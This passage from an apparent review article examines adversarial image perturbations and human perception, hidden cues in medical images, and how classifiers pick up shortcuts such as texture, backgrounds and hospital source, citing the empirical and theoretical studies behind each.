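The permuted set gives the stronger evidence. Accuracy on it was about twice chance for ImageNet-9 but only slightly above chance for CIFAR-10. Another possible explanation is that the robustified pictures still contained some unrelated fragile patterns, as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found for robustified training pictures. If so, one would expect accuracy to fall as the network used for robustifying became more robust, but it did not fall consistently between 1/16 and 1.

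Springer and colleagues also found that networks have more in common when one is slightly robust. An ordinary network correctly classified 58.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures matched to another ordinary network, but 79.9% of those matched to a network trained against changes of 1/16. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class also transferred much better when computed against a slightly robust network. This would make sense if the patterns networks share are often parts of larger, more stable ones.

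The experiment involved no human viewers. The researchers give noses and whiskers as examples of Type B features, but the accuracies don't show which parts of the pictures the networks used or whether people would recognise them.

### Pictures shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether attacks on networks also affect people. Their 38 participants chose between two labels for each picture (cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage). The picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns.

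The researchers computed each perturbation against ten networks at once. They put a layer in front of each network that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze, so that the attack couldn't depend on detail the eye would lose. They also allowed changes of up to 32 steps, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. People could notice these changes but, given enough time, would usually still name the right object.

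As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept its strength and texture but almost eliminated its effect on networks.

| Choice | Participants | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

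To test whether the perturbations merely hid important parts of the picture, such as the edges of an animal's face, Elsayed and colleagues included pictures for which both labels were wrong. For example, they perturbed a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and had people choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of labels, people chose the target label more often than chance, which is hard to explain by lost detail alone.

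*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper with many of the same authors, reports the size of the effect. In its first experiment, attacked pictures raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the controls (95% confidence interval). That experiment has the same number of participants as the 2018 paper, overall and for each pair, so it seems to be a new analysis of the same data and not a replication.

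The 2018 paper concludes that the attacks fool people only when time is short. In the later paper, though, 50 people sorted cats from dogs with no time limit and still had a higher error rate on the attacked pictures (13.5%) than on the controls (8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues accept that perturbations this large may have hidden useful information. A change of 32 steps is also too visible for us to learn much about faint cues.

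### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments. They told most participants that a machine had labelled some pictures and asked them to guess the label. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", which are abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as an object, such as a bagel.

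Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate the average agreement.

| Pictures and choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
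| Abstract patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The experiment with 48 labels looks very different under the two measures. A person counted as above chance after matching the machine on only two of the 48 pictures, and half of the people who matched it on just one counted too. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as above chance. None of the 335 participants in this experiment and a similar one matched the machine on as many as half the pictures.

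Agreement also depended on the other labels available. The network labelled one pattern with a bright orange curve "volcano", and people given random alternatives could choose the same label because nothing else on the list was orange and curved. Dujmović and colleagues showed 100 people ten such pictures, each with the network's label and three random alternatives, and they chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. Another 100 people saw alternatives that shared visible features with the picture, such as "lighter" and "table lamp" for the volcano. They chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

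People seem to have used colours and curves to rule out unlikely answers, which is real but limited agreement. A forced-choice test can't distinguish this from recognition. The human study in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) includes a "Cannot tell" button so that lucky guesses don't count as recognition when a picture has lost most of its information.

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda picture, but thought the reason might be the limits of eyesight rather than how people classify objects. Some such perturbations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the limits of eyesight can't mainly explain the broader gap between people and networks, because networks also make mistakes after plainly visible changes in an object's colour or pose.

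They also made new static pictures that two networks labelled confidently, but people matched these to the labels no better than chance. The coloured dots in such a picture are easy to see but mean nothing to a viewer. So "incomprehensible" does not imply "invisible", or the reverse.

### Choosing the more cat-like omelette

Veerabadran and colleagues came much closer to testing faint cues. They used perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and put two nearly identical versions of a picture side by side, with no time limit. Because both versions showed the same object, the object itself couldn't determine the choice. They ran three main experiments:

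- In one, 389 people chose, for example, the more cat-like of two versions of a cat picture, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other away from it. They favoured the version predicted by the networks by 3 to 5 percentage points more than chance.
- In another, 396 people compared a picture perturbed towards a wrong class with a control in which the perturbation was flipped left to right. The bias was 5 to 7 points.
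- In a third, 389 people compared perturbations towards two different wrong classes, and had to say which version of an omelette looked more like a cat, for instance. The bias was again 5 to 7 points.

These ranges are 95% confidence intervals across all perturbation sizes. Even perturbations of two steps had a measurable effect in each experiment. The average shift was about a fifth of the standard deviation between participants. In the third experiment, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time at this size. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

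The researchers discuss a weakness in each design. A perturbation towards "cat" might simply sharpen a cat picture. The flipped control was less noticeable than the real perturbation, although a further test suggested that people weren't choosing the more distorted picture. The omelette question is strange, and people may have interpreted it in different ways. But in the third experiment, the same pair of pictures got different answers when the question changed from one class to the other, which a general preference for sharper or cleaner pictures can't explain.

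The perturbations that affected people most seem to have followed the structure of the picture. In another experiment at 16 steps, 396 people clearly preferred perturbations made with self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of a picture directly, to those made with convolutional networks. The preferred perturbations contained stronger edges, but edge strength correlated only weakly with individual choices (0.16).

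This is good evidence that small perturbations can affect people, so we can't assume that every change within the limit is invisible. But it doesn't show that people rely on cues that an attack can reverse. An attack also shifts robust features a little, as in the artificial dataset, where the usefulness of shape fell from 0.71 to 0.64. A shift of two percentage points is about what we might see if a perturbation slightly strengthened or weakened edges that people normally use.

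### Robust cues and human judgements

If people failed to recognize a network's cues because those cues were fragile, a network that relied on robust cues should classify pictures as people do. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues tested this with 1,008 artificial pictures. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two adversarially trained networks labeled differently, both with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

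The four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. These figures are not as bad as they sound, because two networks that always give opposite answers must average 50% agreement with people. It is more informative that no network did clearly better than the others, even though people mostly agreed among themselves. The majority answer of the other nine viewers predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

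Results for 17 other adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret because the researchers hadn't used those networks to make or select the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were unusual, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs. But evidently a cue can withstand small adversarial changes even if people don't use it.

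### Patients' race in chest X-rays

Medical images provide the opposite case, in which experts miss a cue that isn't especially delicate. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White), which they treat as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from such images.

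The researchers measured success by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 means perfect separation. On chest X-rays from the dataset used for training, the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99. On datasets from other institutions it was between 0.96 and 0.98, so the cue can't be a mark found only in one hospital's images.

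Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. After training on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC fell to 0.75. This suggests that disease may matter more than the other results indicate, but balancing the data may also have left fewer pictures for training.

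Degrading the pictures weakened the signal without removing it:

- With added noise, the AUC was between 0.74 and 0.80, and with blur it was between 0.64 and 0.72.
- It stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels and was still better than chance at 4 by 4.
- In most cases, one ninth of the picture was enough for almost the same result as the whole.
- Networks trained on pictures without coarse structure kept a high AUC even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays.

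The researchers trained networks on the filtered X-rays, so the last result shows that fine detail contains enough information to predict race, but not that a network trained on ordinary X-rays would still work on filtered ones. Networks trained on coarse structure also did well, so there are probably several cues at different scales rather than one that survives every filter.

Gichoya and colleagues do not list an adversarial attack among their experiments. Surviving blur or noise doesn't show that the race signal would survive such an attack, since even networks trained only on non-robust features coped well with some corrupted X-rays. The signal could therefore be stable across hospitals, survive heavy image corruption, and still consist of features that a tiny perturbation would reverse.

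It is also unclear how far the result extends. Gichoya and colleagues note that Jabbour and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 X-rays, and suggest that the training procedure may explain the difference. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks could predict age and sex from these videos across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't generalise well. The networks seemed to predict race by predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups. This explanation fits the X-ray results less well, because those held up across institutions.

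### Sex in photographs of the retina

Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, are a similar case with better evidence about what people can see. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites tests in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance at identifying a patient's sex from these photographs. For the X-rays, the only evidence is a common belief among radiologists.

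In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.97 for this task. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated that result. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reached 0.93 with software that requires no programming. They trained their model on 173,819 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large health study that had also supplied some of Poplin's data.

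Their network was right 86.5% of the time on Biobank photographs and 78.6% on 252 photographs from a London eye hospital. Much of the difference came from disease at the fovea, the centre of the retina. Accuracy was 85.4% for eyes without foveal disease and 69.4% for eyes with it, which suggests the fovea contains part of the signal. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reported an AUC of 0.80 for a varied group of clinical patients, so the cue may be weaker in a less healthy population.

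Korot and colleagues also tested the network on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to examine properly. It still identified the patient's sex correctly in 77.0% of them. This is more direct evidence of stability than the filtered X-rays, because the network stayed the same and only the test pictures changed, though again nobody ran an adversarial attack on it.

Researchers have identified part of the retinal signal. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that, on average, women's retinas look slightly greener and bluer in photographs, the disc where the optic nerve leaves the eye is more oval, and one of the arteries runs closer to the fovea. A simple statistical model using such measurements reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. The rest of the signal is still unexplained, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension,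 diabetes mellitus, and smoking* calls the features behind the networks' predictions "elusive".

Anyone can see an oval disc, but each difference between the sexes is small compared with the variation among people of the same sex. Suppose that men and women differ by half a standard deviation on each of 16 independent measurements. Someone who used only one measurement would identify a person's sex correctly 60% of the time, which is easy to mistake for guessing, but adding up all 16 would raise that to 84%. Experts can therefore miss a strong signal even if every part of it is visible. Changing each pixel's value by a few steps would not be enough to noticeably alter the disc's shape.

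### Combinations with documented cases

Nobody doubts that some cues are both visible and robust, such as the shapes that appear in pictures matched to an adversarially trained network. The less obvious combinations have these documented cases:

| Cue | Do people perceive it? | Under a small attack | After damage or a change of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panda perturbation | No, it is too small to display | It is the attack | Often fails after a slight rotation or rescaling |
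| Perturbations of 2 to 16 steps | Slightly, in direct comparisons | They are the attack | Also affect networks not used to make them |
| Race in chest X-rays | Experts believe not | Not tested | Persists, but weaker after blur or noise |
| Sex in retinal photographs | Not above chance, though some parts are measurable | Not tested | Mostly persists |

The first two rows describe perturbations, not naturally occurring cues, so they don't establish that people can't perceive non-robust features. The faint patterns from the permuted set are the best candidates for natural cues that are both fragile and invisible, but that experiment didn't measure what people could perceive in them.

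None of these studies documents a cue that people can't perceive and that also withstands adversarial attacks. Researchers could test the obvious candidates, the X-ray and retinal signals, by training networks adversarially on those images and measuring how well they still predict race or sex under attack. If accuracy stayed high, part of the signal would be robust as well as hidden from experts, whereas a fall to chance would suggest that tiny adversarial changes can destroy the signal, even though it survived blur, poor photography and a change of hospital.

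## Which visible shortcuts come from the object, which from the world and which from the dataset?

Nobody can yet say exactly which parts of an X-ray or a retinal photograph reveal a patient's race or sex, so it is hard to explain why those signals still predict race or sex at other hospitals. Visible cues are easier to trace to the object, the world or the dataset.

An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, so it is present wherever the elephant is. Steinmann and colleagues call the correlation between cows and grass world-induced, and the correlation between a hospital's metal token and pneumonia sampling-induced. A cue's origin is a fairly good guide to when it will fail, although some of the best-known cues have more than one origin.

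### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the earlier view that convolutional networks recognise objects much as people do, by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They used "cue-conflict" pictures, whose shape and texture belong to different categories, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, using style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another.

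People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. Four networks classified the same pictures. The percentages below exclude the many answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

| Viewer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
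| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Other results also suggested that the networks relied on texture more than shape. They did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most shapes, had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But the preference for texture wasn't built into the architecture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, it chose the shape 81% of the time.

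Texture is an unusual shortcut because it is a real feature of the object. Elephant skin distinguishes elephants from cats in every country and in every dataset of ordinary photographs. Relying on texture counts as a shortcut only if the task's designers wanted the classifier to use shape, and it fails mainly on images such as sketches and silhouettes, which keep an animal's shape but not its surface.

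### Taking away one cue at a time

For several years, the cue-conflict test was the standard evidence that networks see texture where people see shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that it measures the wrong thing. A network might go by texture when the two cues disagree, perhaps because the texture is more prominent, and still manage well without it. They also have three criticisms of how the original researchers carried out the test:

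- The textures contained other cues, including colour and pieces of outline. For manufactured objects the problem is easy to see, because the "texture" of a bottle was a picture of many bottles.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appeared in only one place. That gave the texture an advantage with networks that add up evidence from all over the image.
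- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, the form of an object's parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from category names rather than icons.

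The table gives each viewer's accuracy as a share of that viewer's accuracy on the unaltered pictures. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions.

| Viewer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
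| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

A network that only counted surface patterns should stay accurate under the 6 by 6 shuffle, because each tile is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its texture. But the standard ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy, so it seems to depend on structures larger than a patch of fur and smaller than a whole animal, perhaps faces and wheels. The same architecture did far better after modern training, and CLIP came very close to the human results.

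The comparison between shape and texture is less even than it looks in the table. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. The 80% in the texture column is therefore the accuracy on images that kept about half their texture. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between tiles, which might themselves confuse a network. Newer networks may be less affected by this kind of damage because modern training often involves cutting pieces out of pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces cues without eliminating them and can leave artefacts.

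They also tried the method on networks trained on other kinds of image. Those trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture, as one might expect if the task is to tell a field from a housing estate. Those trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour. Claims about which features networks rely on therefore need to specify the training data.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that the older test is unreliable, but think Burgert and colleagues didn't fully account for low-level texture. They found that the cue-conflict pictures are hard to recognise. When ImageNet networks could choose from all thousand labels, they named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. Even people often disagreed about the textures. Their agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where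 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Reporting only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers hides this problem. The ratio is the same for a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognises 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues therefore show each cue separately, using ten categories that people know by their shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they know by their texture, such as strawberries. They score how high the correct label ranks among all the labels. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, a ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures.

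The new figure has limitations too. It depends on how recognisable the researchers made each set of pictures, and it measures what a network can do with a cue on its own, which might differ from how the network weighs that cue in an ordinary photograph. Still, two different methods have failed to find a strong general preference for texture. The original 77.9% is probably a fair description of how one network handled some strange pictures, but a poor guide to what it needs in ordinary ones.

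### Backgrounds

A background is outside the object, so researchers can remove or replace it more cleanly than a texture. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this in *Noise or Signal* (2020) with ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. They first trained networks on pictures with the object removed. These networks correctly classified about 40 to 50% of the original test pictures, compared with 11% for guessing.

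Part of that accuracy might come from the object. The blacked-out or filled-in area shows roughly how big the object was, and a network trained only on objects, without backgrounds, got about 23% right on the background-only pictures. The backgrounds themselves still account for much of the accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether networks rely on backgrounds even when the object is present by cutting out the objects and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Cutting and pasting itself does some damage, so the fair comparison is between a random background from the same class and a random background from any class. The table shows the results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on the nine classes.

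| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from any class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

The wrong sort of background lowered the first network's accuracy by 6 percentage points and the second's by 14. Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They tried training on narrower categories and on more pictures, but neither had much effect.

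The worst backgrounds are also more misleading than the average suggests. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class. A few insect backgrounds were especially effective, and the most effective one made a network classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects. This search resembles an adversarial attack, except that the change to the image is easy to see.

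A good classifier takes the background into account. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, and that grass is 19 times as likely behind a cow as behind a camel. If an animal is so blurred that it could equally be either, the grass justifies 95% confidence that it is a cow. If the animal is in plain view and its shape is 1,000 times as likely for a camel, the grass should lower the odds of a camel from 1,000 to 1 to about 53 to 1, which is still 98% confidence. Using the background in this way is good reasoning, and people do it too, especially when an object is hard to make out.

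A classifier can give the background too much weight compared with the animal, and the figure of 19 can be wrong in a new place. An i.i.d. test won't reveal the second problem. Xiao and colleagues suspect that networks also have the first, because people can recognise the object in most ImageNet pictures without the background. But they found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were usually both better at using backgrounds and less easily misled by them.

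### New camera sites

Beery and colleagues tested what happens when the place really changes. They used 57,868 wildlife pictures from 20 fixed automatic cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and at nine new sites. The region and the kinds of animals were the same.

| Pictures | Error at the training sites | Error at new sites |
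|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Animal only, cropped | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping halved the errors, but they still more than doubled at a new site, which suggests that the background was not the whole problem. A cropped picture still includes some background around the animal, and it is still affected by the site's lighting and the camera's angle and characteristics. The overall mix of species was similar at the old and new sites, so it probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these pictures, together with others from the Serengeti, to test how well a model performs in a different region.

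The correlation here is harder to classify by origin than the one between cows and grass. Each site has its own mix of species, partly because animals prefer certain habitats, and that part is world-induced. But the cameras never move, so a network can use a particular rock or bush to identify the site, and therefore the animals that usually walk past it. A network that associated one bush with coyotes would be relying on where biologists happened to put a camera.

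### Birds on pasted backgrounds

Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes this uncertainty because they built the correlation on purpose. They pasted pictures of birds onto backgrounds, usually putting waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The correlation imitates a world-induced one, but strictly speaking it is sampling-induced, since the researchers decided how often the background would match the bird.

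Because researchers know the background of every picture, they can divide the test pictures into four groups, one for each kind of bird on each kind of background. *Worst-group accuracy* is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. In one setting of *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) started with random backgrounds, then gave 15 out of every 16 pictures a background that matched the bird. About half of the rest would match by chance, so about 97% match in all. A classifier that used only the background would have an average accuracy of about 97% on such pictures and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

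A real network usually uses the bird as well, so it does better than that. But it can still do no better than guessing on the unusual groups, even when its average accuracy is excellent.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested which layers of a network are responsible for the shortcut. They trained some layers on pictures with a misleading cue and the rest on pictures without one, then compared the errors. No single group of layers accounted for the whole effect. The early layers contributed mostly by picking up the misleading cue, and the later ones mostly by losing features that would have worked on clean pictures. A network that learns to rely on the background therefore also seems to become worse at using the bird.

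### Pneumonia and the hospital

With hospital scans, the correlation comes from how the data was assembled. Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new scans from both sources and on scans from Indiana. The table gives the AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| New scans from Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
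| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together, ranked by hospital only | 0.861 |

The last row comes from a rule that uses only the hospital where a scan was taken and nothing about the lungs. It gives every Mount Sinai scan a higher score than every NIH scan, because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of scans, against 1.2% at NIH). If you pick one scan with pneumonia and one without from the pooled data, there is about a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, in which case the rule ranks them correctly.

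The network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. This explains how the first network could score 0.931 on the pooled scans but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the individual hospitals, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore mostly the loss of an advantage unrelated to diagnosis. The Indiana figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia.

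Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by choosing new training sets from the same two hospitals. When 5% of the patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network did about equally well on new scans from those hospitals and on scans from Indiana. When the rate was 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other, the network did better on the pooled scans from the two hospitals but not on those from Indiana. Since the hospitals and the number of scans stayed the same, the difference in disease rates must have caused the change. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy at a new hospital, which could have many causes.

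### COVID-19 scans from two sources

Early in the pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients and often took them from one source and the healthy scans from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated such a dataset. It combined 408 scans of patients with COVID-19, many copied from figures in scientific articles, with 112,120 NIH scans of patients without it. Any systematic difference between the two sources, however trivial, predicts the label perfectly.

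Networks trained on this dataset did very well on new scans from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on scans from the Valencia region of Spain. Training on the Spanish scans and testing on the others gave a similar drop. This surprised the researchers, who had expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish scans because those with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

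DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network didn't explain it. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of the Spanish patients might have had no visible signs of the disease on their scans. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen such signs.

DeGrave and colleagues then edited the scans to find out which cues mattered. Technicians mark the left or right side of an X-ray with a letter, and the style of that letter differed between the sources. Swapping the markers between a scan with COVID-19 and one without shifted the network's predictions in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, which imitates a different patient position, also made the network more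 likely to predict COVID-19. The networks did detect some real signs of lung disease, but the researchers conclude that these account for only a minority of the networks' performance.

The most worrying finding is that the performance that survived may also depend on shortcuts. Networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, and some differences in positioning were common to both datasets. If any of these is correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a network can use it and still pass the external test.

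*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to look for particular shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. The researchers built networks that respond to a single property of a scan, such as its sharpness, and tested whether these could separate COVID-19 scans from the rest. Sharpness and contrast each predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections assembled by medical professionals.

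### Why training picks up the easy cue

In the artificial dataset from the section on definitions, the shape was noisy, so adding another cue made the classifier more accurate. That can't explain why a network uses another cue when the shape always gives the right answer. A clear photograph of a cow contains everything needed to recognise it, so a network could in principle ignore the grass.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why classifiers use the background even when shape alone is enough to tell cows from camels. It analyses a *maximum-margin* classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every training picture a score of at least 1 in favour of the correct animal. Simple classifiers trained by gradient descent gradually approach this solution. In the simplest version of the problem,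 all cows have the same shape score, and so do all camels. A maximum-margin classifier then gives the background no weight, however strongly it correlates with the animal. Real data must therefore differ from this simple case in some way that leads classifiers to use the background.

They found two differences, which they call skews. The *geometric skew* arises because real cows vary. A classifier that uses shape alone needs larger weights as the number of pictures it has to fit grows, probably because a bigger collection contains more hard cases. If it also uses the background, it can fit the same pictures with smaller weights. The background is enough to classify most of them, the cows on grass and the camels on sand, so the shape weights need to be only large enough for the few exceptions.

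Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the pictures. If the background is coded as +1 or −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

When exceptions are rare, r is small. With r = 0.04, the background's weight is at least 0.6. Changing the background from grass to sand then moves the score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify any cow whose score was 1. When exceptions are nearly as hard to fit as the full set, r is close to 1 and the weight must be small. With r = 0.9, it is at most 0.11.

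The effect also occurs in data other than pictures. Nagarajan and colleagues took data on people's habits and body measurements, from which a linear classifier could predict the level of obesity perfectly. They selected 581 people for whom using public transport went with one level of obesity and ten for whom the link was reversed. A classifier trained on this selection was 99.5% accurate for people who fitted the pattern and 57.2% accurate for people who didn't.

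The *statistical skew* comes from stopping training after a limited time. At the start, all pictures have about the same loss, so gradient descent increases each weight in proportion to how strongly its cue correlates with the label. If the shape always matches the label and the background matches it 95% of the time, the background's weight grows 0.9 times as fast as the shape's. As the loss falls, the gradients shrink, so training corrects this early mistake more and more slowly. The background's influence relative to the shape's declines roughly as 1 divided by the logarithm of the training time. At that rate, the influence that remains after 1,000 steps would take until about step 1,000,000 to halve.

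To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers started with a dataset in which a coloured line was unrelated to the label. They then added copies of the pictures in which the line matched the label until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Copies don't change which pictures a classifier has to fit, so there is no geometric skew. The network trained with the copies still relied more on the line.

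LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a related result for a small neural network instead of a linear classifier. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method.) The intended rule is XOR ("exclusive or"). Two of the inputs are each +1 or −1, and the label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither input alone predicts the label. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in nearly every example.

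At the start of training, the shortcut is the only one of the three inputs that correlates with the label by itself, so the network learns it first, and exponentially fast. Soon the network classifies almost all the examples correctly and confidently, so they contribute little to the gradient, and the exceptions are too few for the network to learn much about XOR from them. Its accuracy approaches 100% on the examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions, even after it has trained on enough examples that it would have learned XOR without the shortcut.

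This result holds only when the correlation is so strong that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions is fixed, the network eventually learns XOR as well, though it keeps the shortcut. This seems closer to what usually happens with photographs, where networks use both the bird and the water.

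### Does this explain the faint patterns too?

The main theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues covers only a cue with two values, such as grass or sand, but they also tried a cue spread over many faint pixels, the same kind as Goh's ensembles. The task was to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They gave each picture an extra layer in which every pixel was either 0 or 0.1 and had a 55% or 60% chance of matching the label. One such pixel is almost useless, but a classifier that added up all 784 would be right more than 99% of the time, even at 55%. When the researchers reversed the pattern in the test pictures, the network's accuracy fell to zero.

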